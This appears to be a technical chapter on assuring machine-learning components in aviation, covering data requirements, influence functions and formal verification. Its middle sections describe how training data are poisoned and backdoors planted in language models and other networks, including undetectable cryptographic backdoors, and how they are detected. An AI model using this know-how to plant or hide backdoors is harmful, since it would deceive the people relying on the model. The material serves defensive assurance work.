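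Suppose that 60% of landings in service will be in clear weather, 25% under overcast skies, 10% in haze and 5% in mist, and that a collection of 1,000 approaches has 700, 220, 70 and 10 of these:

100²/600 + 30²/250 + 30²/100 + 40²/50 ≈ 61

If the collection had the right proportions, chance would produce a result above 7.8 once in 20 times. A result of 61 therefore shows that the proportions are wrong, and more than half of that figure comes from the shortage of mist. EASA wants developers to choose the test and its requirements before seeing the results, so that they do not pick a method that happens to favour their data.

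A collection can pass such tests for every listed parameter and still contain the wrong kinds of pictures. EASA accepts that these parameters may not describe images in enough depth, since nobody can codify every possible background. It mentions several methods that analyse the images themselves. One is principal component analysis, which reduces each picture to two or three numbers that preserve as much of the variation between pictures as possible. These numbers are then plotted, and an empty region in the plot may reveal missing data. However, a small difference in a picture can greatly affect the detector but hardly change the plot.

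Another method uses a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended domain. Developers check that the estimate is high for data known to come from the domain and low for data known to come from outside it. The method doesn't require labels, but it does require examples from outside the domain, and the function may miss differences that don't appear in those examples.

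EASA's 2024 guidance left much of the detail to the MLEAP project, which Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out over two years. The researchers identified more than 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. They tried methods for measuring these qualities on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation data. The aviation tasks were transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and using ACAS Xu to avoid collisions.

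The results were useful but fell well short of a measurement. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that no method they tested could isolate even a few of the factors, so experts still have to interpret the output. They found almost no tools made for the purpose, so they relied on more general measures, such as the similarity between samples. They dismissed few of the methods, but their experiments on speech data gave no helpful results. They consider classification systems reasonably well covered and other types much less so. That matters for a runway detector, which outputs positions rather than classes.

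The main difficulty is that an objective measurement requires knowing the true range and distribution of what the component will meet. Developers who knew this would have much less need for the measurement, and better tools would not remove this difficulty. Galibert and colleagues also point out that representative data and good coverage of rare cases conflict, because a model needs more examples of a rare case than representative data would contain.

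Engineers can partly resolve the conflict for test data by measuring the error rate separately in each condition and weighting the results by how common each condition is. The hypothetical detector does badly when a low sun shines into the camera. It meets its target if this happens in 1% of landings, but at 3% it would be wrong about once in 6,300 landings and miss the target. A modest mistake about where and when people fly could therefore change whether the detector appears to meet its target, even with a perfect test set for each condition.

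Correcting an imbalance in the training data does not always help. Galibert and colleagues tried two corrections on the data for ACAS Xu, and neither clearly improved the model's performance on new data.

### Estimating how much data is enough

Developers usually estimate the amount of training data they need from a learning curve. They train the model on increasing amounts of data, measure the error on held-back data each time, and extend the trend. Suppose that the hypothetical detector is wrong in 8% of landings after training on 1,000 approaches, 4% after 10,000 and 2% after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in data halves the error, which fits the curve

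error ≈ 0.64 × n^(−0.3)

where n is the number of approaches. Reaching one error in 10,000 landings at this rate would take more than four trillion approaches. The estimate is unreliable so far beyond the measurements, but it does show that collecting more of the same data will not meet the target. The developers would need a better model, a narrower domain or data chosen for the cases where the detector fails.

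The curve may also flatten misleadingly because the data lack variety. If all the approaches come from ten airfields, the detector may reach a point where further flights there bring little improvement. The error could be low as well as stable, because the held-back data come from the same airfields. Measuring the curve again as the number of airfields grows would show whether variety or quantity is the limit.

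Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee instead of a trend. EASA gives a formula that limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in service:

gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a family of models can assign labels in every possible way. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is. For a detector with a VC dimension of one million and ten million independent training pictures, the limit is about 0.55. The error rate in service could be up to 55 percentage points higher than in training, so the limit is too loose to be useful. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about two million billion pictures.

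EASA concludes that such limits are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. In MLEAP's experiments, Galibert and colleagues obtained precise limits for networks of moderate size but inconclusive ones for deep networks. Developers can get tighter limits from a large, separate test set, and these limits depend mainly on the testing rather than the training data. Both approaches assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

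### Simulated data

When developers cannot collect enough examples, the simplest way to make more is to rotate, crop or darken existing pictures and adjust the labels to match. However, the new pictures still show the same airfields. A simulator can produce scenes that nobody has filmed, such as an approach far too steep to fly safely, and can give the exact position of the runway's corners. But its pictures reflect its programmers' assumptions about light, rain and surfaces. A detector could learn to rely on a regularity in them, such as unnaturally sharp runway edges, that real pictures lack.

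EASA prefers that developers collect test data from the real world and add simulated data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of normal flight. It makes an exception for learned components that imitate an existing calculation, because the original calculation can supply all the correct answers.

To measure the gap between simulation and reality, developers can recreate real approaches in the simulator, matching the position, light and weather, and compare the results. If the hypothetical detector is wrong in one of 500 simulated landings and one of 100 matching real ones, its error rate is five times as high in reality, at least in the conditions of those flights. A simulator's accuracy is hardest to establish where real data are scarce, which is also where simulation is most useful. For example, the developers might want to apply the same factor to simulated landings in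 heavy mist, but they cannot check it without real landings in heavy mist.

Simulated data still has value as evidence. If the detector fails in a simulated scene that experts consider realistic, the developers have a possible fault to investigate. Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulator may leave out conditions that would cause the detector to fail.

### Models trained on someone else's data

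Many developers start from a network that another organisation has already trained and continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own, a practice called transfer learning. According to EASA, this works because the early layers of an image network learn general features, such as edges and colours, that are useful for many tasks, so developers often leave them unchanged and retrain the final layers. Transfer learning complicates assurance because the original developer may not reveal which data it used, in which case the buyer cannot check those data for wrong labels, gaps or deliberate tampering.

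EASA's 2024 guidance allows developers to use trained models from outside suppliers. Before reusing one, the developer has to compare its original purpose and operating conditions with the new ones, and check whether its performance and documentation are adequate. If the developer uses the model without further training, EASA requires only a new test set, which must meet the data requirements. The developer can rely on the supplier's documentation for several objectives about the original training. If that documentation is insufficient, the developer has to meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible without the original data.

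For transfer learning, the developer has to manage the new training, validation and test data in the normal way. EASA also wants the developer to analyse the original model's functions and deactivate any that the new component does not use. This is straightforward when a function has its own output. If the original network could classify 1,000 kinds of object, for example, the developer can remove the outputs for cats and bicycles. But the network's inner parameters serve many outputs, so whatever it learned from pictures of cats and bicycles may still affect how it processes images of a runway.

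Hidden training data also make it harder to keep the test data independent. If the supplier trained the model on pictures from the internet, a developer who tests it on public pictures of runways cannot tell whether those pictures were in the training data. The simplest solution is to fly new approaches and take pictures after the supplier has finished training. The new pictures cannot have been in the training data, although other pictures of the same airfields may have been.

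In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third version of its guidance for comment. It adds further techniques, including *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by trial and error, often in simulated scenarios, and *symbolic AI*, which reasons from a written base of knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, assurance therefore covers the correctness and completeness of scenarios and knowledge bases as well as data sets. The essay also reports that the draft allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, if their performance is carefully evaluated and they are used only for functions within strict limits on criticality.

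This approach is hard to reconcile with EASA's general position. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". EASA suggests that regulators ask how developers selected, labelled and protected their data sets, and whether the data are representative. A company that builds a runway detector on a purchased model can answer these questions only for the data it added. For the rest, it has to rely on the supplier's documents and on tests of the finished component. This reliance is a good reason to keep such models out of the most critical functions.

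## Finding out what the training data did to the behaviour

Any assurance argument has to address the training data explicitly, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. The argument also has to connect the data to the finished network, because the network can fail even if the data pass every check for completeness, balance and accuracy.

### Several rules can fit the same data

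Suppose again that every training picture for the hypothetical runway detector shows grass, this time growing right up to the runway's edge. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose too that the detector uses only two measurements from each picture, the position r of the runway's edge and the position g where the grass begins:

estimate = a·r + b·g

In the training pictures g equals r, so the loss is zero whenever a + b = 1. A detector that finds the runway (a = 1, b = 0) therefore fits the training data exactly as well as one that finds the grass (a = 0, b = 1).

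The result depends on where training starts. The loss has the same slope in a as in b, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at each step, and the difference between them stays fixed. Training that starts at a = 0.2 and b = 0 ends at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, while training that starts at a = −0.3 and b = 0.5 ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Both detectors make no errors on any held-out picture with grass. At a desert airfield, where g is zero, the first puts the edge at 60% of its true position and the second at 10%.

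In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. They trained models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The models scored about equally on ordinary test data but differed considerably under changed conditions. The study included image classifiers and medical imaging models.

A shortcut is a learned rule that works on the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, a network can learn to follow the grass or to take snow as evidence for bears. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because the networks learn only the aspects of an image that the training task requires.

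Newer evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme on tampered models that is run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes untampered models that had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. The report calls these weaknesses "natural trojans" because an attacker could exploit them much like deliberately planted ones.

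Engineers can test for a suspected shortcut by breaking the link between the two features. They could replace the grass with sand in some test pictures and leave the runway unchanged. If the estimate moves, the detector relies on the grass. This test works only for shortcuts somebody has thought of.

Training ten detectors on the same data with different random seeds is a more general check. If they disagree widely on pictures of desert airfields, the data don't determine how a detector behaves on such pictures, and the developers need more examples. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data are sufficient, since all ten may have learned the same shortcut if it was easier to learn than the runway.

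### Measuring influence by retraining

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. Most define an example's influence as the change that would follow if developers removed it and trained the model again. *CUPID*, which applies attribution to the data that robots learn from, uses this definition:

influence of z on x = f(x, trained without z) − f(x, trained with z)

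Here z is a training example, x is a test case and f is any measure of performance, such as the detector's error in pixels.

Measuring this directly takes a new training run for every example. If the hypothetical detector learns from 100,000 approaches and takes a day to train, removing each approach in turn would occupy one machine for 274 years. One run per example isn't enough either, because changing the seed also changes the network. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) gives an idea of the cost. It used GPT2-small, a small language model, with only 1,024 training sequences. The researchers removed 50 of these one at a time and repeated everything with 50 seeds, alongside models trained on the full data:

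50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs

That was the price of measuring the influence of 50 examples.

Removing single pictures would also give misleading results for the runway detector. Each approach contains 600 nearly identical pictures, so the network would still train on 599 like the one removed. Each picture could have almost no influence by itself, even if the approach as a whole determined how the detector behaves at that airfield.

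It makes more sense to remove whole airfields. With 50 airfields and five seeds, the developers would need 5 × (1 + 50) = 255 training runs, or about 26 days on ten machines. The results would show, for example, whether the detector's performance on desert runways depends on a single desert airfield. Retraining in this way provides the most direct evidence of influence that a developer can offer. It is practical for a network of this size but not for a large purchased model, because only the supplier has that model's training data and each run is expensive.

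### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example, using only the trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. The method uses calculus to work out the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight in the loss, then extrapolates to complete removal.

Let L(θ) be the average loss over n training examples. Training has found parameters θ* at the bottom of a valley, where the gradient ∇L is zero. If one example z, with loss ℓ(z, θ), gets a small extra weight ε, the bottom of the valley moves to a point where

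∇L(θ) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Close to θ*, the first term is approximately H(θ − θ*). H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss curves in every direction. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

θ − θ* ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of f at the test case gives the estimate:

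change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The gradient at the training example z shows how strongly the loss on z depends on each parameter, and the gradient at the test case shows how strongly the output depends on each parameter. The inverse Hessian makes the effect larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat, since the other examples do little to constrain the parameters there.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate this is. Suppose it fits its parameter θ to the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimising half the average squared difference. The best value is the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the measurement 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing that measurement will change θ by −3/4. The true change is −1, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. With four measurements the estimate is three quarters of the true change, and with 1,000 it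 would be 99.9%.

The error is larger for groups of examples. Practitioners usually estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the influences of its members. The measurement 3 has a gradient of zero, so the predicted effect of removing both 3 and 6 is still −0.75. The true effect is −1.5, because the mean falls from 3 to 1.5 when only 1 and 2 remain. Even adding the exact effects of the two separate removals would give only −1.

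Neural networks raise further problems for influence functions. In the example with the grass, the loss is flat along the line a + b = 1, so the Hessian has no inverse. Practitioners add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, but the estimates then depend on the constant they choose. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single valley, whereas a network's loss typically has many, and a retrained network may end up in a different one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) notes that guarantees based on influence functions can be inaccurate for such models.

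The size of the Hessian is another problem, because it has an entry for every pair of parameters. A network with 13,000 parameters has a Hessian of 169 million entries, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. With 10 billion parameters, the Hessian has 10²⁰ entries, which would fill 400 million terabytes at four bytes each.

Practical methods therefore never build the full table. Some compute only the product of the Hessian with one gradient at a time and approach the answer in small steps. Others assume that parameters in different layers do not interact, so they need only a much smaller table for each layer. Still others compress every gradient to a few thousand numbers. *Better Hessians Matter* compared several approximations and found that the more accurate ones give better estimates of influence. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) instead samples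 many sets of parameters close to the trained ones and measures whether the losses on z and x rise and fall together.

### How well the estimates match real retraining

Most researchers judge these estimates with the linear datamodelling score. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes one version, in which researchers remove random groups of examples, retrain several times without each group using different random seeds, and average the change in the output. They then predict each change by adding up the estimated influences of the examples in the group. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, which is 1 if both put the groups in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

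Suppose that removing four groups from the runway data actually raises the error by 2, 3, 5 and 9 pixels, and an attribution method predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The rank correlation is as high as 0.8, even though the method ranked the wrong group as most important and its predictions were between 12 and 30 times too small. *LoRIF* computes its correlations separately for each test case, so attribution scores for different cases don't need a common scale. A high correlation is therefore a reason to trust the method's ranking of examples, but not to use the predicted influences as quantities in a safety argument.

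The published tests also use small models and data sets. *Bayesian Influence Functions* reports experiments with ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. All the methods it compared did better when they had fewer training examples to score, which is discouraging for a detector trained on 60 million pictures.

A ranking is still enough for some jobs, such as finding wrong labels. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) used each example's influence on its own loss to find mislabelled images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. If a 7 is labelled as a 1, the network can learn that label only from the image itself, because the other 7s are labelled correctly. This method would help to find a single runway picture with a misplaced corner. It would probably miss a mistake that the labelling team made consistently,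 such as marking the start of the paving instead of the landing threshold, because the network could learn each wrong label from the others.

Attribution can also help to investigate a failure. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores a group of training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction would become if that group were removed. In controlled attacks, the method found the planted training examples. But it needs a suspicious output to start from, so it is more useful after an incident than before approval.

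The same mathematics can guide data collection. *CUPID* (2025) reverses the sign of the formula to estimate the effect of adding an example. Developers of the runway detector could use this estimate to rank new landing approaches before paying people to label them.

### Deliberate tampering

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change a model's behaviour. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Ordinary test data don't contain the trigger, so testing on them won't detect the backdoor.

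In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Security researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

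Random inspection is less likely to find a fixed number of poisoned documents as the data set grows. The 600-million-parameter model was normally trained on about 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest model on 260 billion. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, an inspector who reads 10,000 random documents has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned documents in the smaller data set, and about a 1% chance in the larger one.

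The finding has limits. Gibberish is a crude effect, chosen because it is easy to measure during training. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, and the poison's effect slowly weakened. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned public discussions to make models prefer one named option over another, and found that later training can remove more of the effect from larger models. After being trained to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, whereas one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

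All these results concern language models, and nobody has shown that a constant number of examples is enough to poison a camera-based detector. But vision systems are vulnerable too. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues cite a 2022 attack on lane detection for self-driving cars that used a traffic cone as the trigger. The developers of the runway detector can protect footage they film themselves, but they have much less control over a model bought from a supplier that trained it on pictures from the internet.

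### Searching for backdoors

TrojAI began in 2020 to detect tampering in finished models, since many buyers never see the training data. In each round, the US standards institute NIST tested research teams' detectors on a mixture of clean and tampered models. The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector can learn from a reference set of clean and tampered models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably changes the model's output. It takes more computation but worked better than weight analysis on larger models.

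The usual measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One detector scored about 0.9 across 3,839 language-processing models. On object detection, the task most similar to finding a runway, the best detector in a later round scored 0.926. Several detectors scored 1.0 on language models with 7 billion parameters.

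The perfect scores came from a round in which the planted triggers worked at least 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to chance. Only 12 models met the conditions for this test, so the exact scores mean little. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers hardly affected detection. Reese and colleagues also report that detectors tended to overfit to the models of a particular round, that methods for images often failed on language, and that natural trojans caused false alarms. The programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters.

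A buyer also has to allow for how rare tampering is. About half of the models in a typical test were tampered with. Suppose only one in 1,000 models on the market is, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of clean models. Fewer than 1% of the models it flags would be tampered with. A model that passes would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. The scan is worth doing, but it provides only modest evidence for a component whose failure could be catastrophic.

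If a scan finds a backdoor, the safest response is to discard the model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because defenders can reduce its effect but cannot be certain that the model is clean.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard, as most experts believe.

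One method can add a backdoor to any classifier and hide it from a buyer who can only run the model. The method adds a check based on digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. An attacker with the key can make tiny changes to an input so that it carries a valid signature, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Without the key, the buyer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ, so no number of tests will uncover the backdoor.

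A stronger construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every parameter and all the training data. The trainer uses clean data and the prescribed algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the starting parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, including ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to some deep networks, if the first layer is a fixed random compression of the input and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Neither result covers the networks that engineers normally use for camera images, but they show that even a perfect audit of the training data cannot rule out a backdoor if someone else ran the training.

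The theorems assume a dishonest trainer, so the best defence is to control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer used them. A developer who trains the runway detector in-house can go further by recording the data, code and random numbers, so that an independent team can repeat the run and compare the parameters.

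It may also be possible to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on an idea that is easiest to see with a linear function f. To find f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query looks random, so the trigger in x never reaches the model. This depends on the correct answers having a known mathematical structure, and nobody knows of such a structure for pictures of runways.

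Backdoors planted only through poisoned labels are less of a threat in theory. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule, given access to the model and as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used. If the model learned the rule by training on such examples, the defender can learn it by the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The result doesn't help a defender notice the backdoor, and the defender still needs a source of labelled examples, such as an investigation after an attack. Still, it gives developers another reason to keep control of the training run, because an attack limited to poisoned labels is easier to analyse.

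### Proving that a few altered examples cannot matter

Certified training proves a limit on the harm that altered training examples could do, without needing to find them. At every training step, Sosnin and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. The bounds cover every value the parameter could have reached if an attacker had altered up to n examples in the way the analysis allows. After the last step, the method checks the model's outputs for all parameter values within the bounds. If a prediction is the same for all of them, no permitted alteration could have changed it.

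To allow for examples that an attacker replaces completely, the training procedure clips each example's gradient so that no entry is larger than κ or smaller than −κ. Replacing n examples in a batch of b can then directly change each entry of the average gradient by at most

2nκ / b

If each example's gradient is clipped to a norm of at most κ, replacing ten examples could directly change the average gradient by up to 0.2κ in a batch of 100, but only 0.002κ in a batch of 10,000. The indirect effects are harder to limit, because once the parameters are uncertain, so are the gradients of all the clean examples at the next step, and the bounds widen as training continues. Useful guarantees therefore often require large batches or short training, and they are weaker for wider or deeper networks.

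The method has worked on small networks. One, with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, predicted household electricity use. Another classified retinal scans using two convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across the image, and one ordinary layer. For this second network, the analysis covered only retraining the final layer, with up to 10% of each training batch altered.

An older method gives stronger guarantees by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. Each altered example affects only one model. If 3,000 models choose between two answers and vote 1,800 to 1,200, an attacker would have to alter at least 300 examples to force a tie. In a comparison on handwritten digits, an ensemble of this size gave better guarantees than Sosnin and colleagues' method in every case, but took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds. Ensembles suit digits because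 a model can learn them from few examples. If the developers of the runway detector divided 100,000 approaches among 3,000 models, each model would learn from about 33.

Exact answers are possible only for much smaller problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes all of training as one optimisation problem whose solution is the worst possible attack. The models it tests have a single linear layer. On a data set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels.

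These guarantees cover only changes to the data. They assume that the starting parameters and the order of the examples are fixed and known, so they don't protect against a trainer who tampers with the random numbers. They also take the original data as the reference. If training on those data makes the detector rely on the grass, a certificate may show that no small change to the data would stop it.

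### What an assessor can conclude

An assessor of the runway detector might receive several kinds of evidence about its training data. Each supports a fairly narrow conclusion.

| Evidence | What the assessor can conclude | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without a chosen group of examples | How much the behaviour depends on that group | Small image classifiers and language models |
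| Influence estimates | Which examples to inspect first | Mainly image classifiers and language models, with some work on robot data |
| Differences between seeds under changed conditions | Where the data leave the behaviour open | Image classifiers, including medical ones |
| A clean result from a backdoor scan | Backdoors like those in the scanner's tests are less likely | Image, language and other models, up to 7 billion parameters |
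| Certified training | No alteration within the stated limit could change the certified outputs | Small networks for electricity use, digits and medical images |

Researchers have not shown that any of these methods works for a complete aircraft or vehicle. Most tests have scored one output at a time, but the runway detector's outputs steer the aircraft, which changes the next picture. A group of training examples might shift every estimate by half a pixel in the same direction. Its influence on any one estimate would look negligible, but filtering would not remove the shift, and the aircraft would settle on a slightly wrong path. Another group might cause one large error that the filter discards. Developers who use attribution for such a component should therefore measure the training data's influence on the landing, for example on the aircraft's sideways error at the runway threshold.

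## Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification analyzes the trained network itself, so a proof holds regardless of the data used to train it. A proof can also cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. But engineers must specify exactly which inputs the proof covers and which outputs are unacceptable.

### What a proof states

A proof task consists of a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs Y. The claim is:

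if x is in X, then f(x) is not in Y

For the hypothetical runway detector, X might contain every picture that differs from one photograph by at most two grey levels per pixel. Y would contain every output that places a corner of the runway more than five pixels from its true position. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is in Y. It finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

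*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. Neither quality is enough by itself, since a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "proved" would be complete. Soundness matters more for a safety argument, because an incomplete verifier may fail to show that a safe component is safe, whereas an unsound one may report that an unsafe component is safe.

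### One small network, three methods

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each take any value between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of its parts. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. Interval arithmetic treats the inputs to the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on x₂. The first ReLU outputs 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1, so y cannot reach 4.

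A linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence. For an input z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2):

ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1

The line and the two arms of the ReLU graph enclose a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. Applying it to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound falls to 3, which still isn't enough.

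The third method splits the problem according to the sign of each ReLU's input. Within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula, and its maximum is easy to find:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the requirement holds. But the number of cases doubles with every neuron, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

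Branch-and-bound combines the second and third methods by splitting only where the relaxation is too loose. In the example, a verifier could first split on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the relaxation of the second gives y ≤ 2, so this half needs no further work. If the sum is positive, the relaxation still gives 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Both of those cases have a maximum of 2, and the proof takes three final cases instead of four. The saving can be much larger in larger networks, because fixing a few neurons often narrows the input ranges of many others so much that they can no longer change sign.

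For a network with many layers, verifiers carry linear bounds like these from layer to layer, a method called bound propagation. They also need lower bounds. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never rises above ReLU(z), so the verifier can choose the slope. In the example, a slope of 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while a slope of 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent and uses the information from each split to tighten the bounds further. It won an annual competition for verifiers in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools all combined bound propagation with branch-and-bound and ran on graphics processors.

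Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete when used alone, though enough splitting makes them complete for ReLU networks. According to the description of the tool PyRAT in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it will always reach an answer for such networks, with the usual caveat "given enough time".

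### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Researchers' first realistic test was the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its designers had computed the best turn for every situation and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

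Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that this was not enough because faults could lie between the tested points. They extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Their program, also called Reluplex, treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

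| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring instruction | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
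| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network outputs "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is far enough away, the network outputs "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never outputs a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left", the network repeats it or outputs "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

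Reluplex also proved two further properties of single networks. The counterexamples it found were at least as informative as the proofs. The counterexample to the last property in the table confirmed a disagreement with the original lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to the second property arose because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous instruction, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the other aircraft is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable, which meant that the error was in the property. Whether a property is right is a matter of validation, which a verifier cannot settle.

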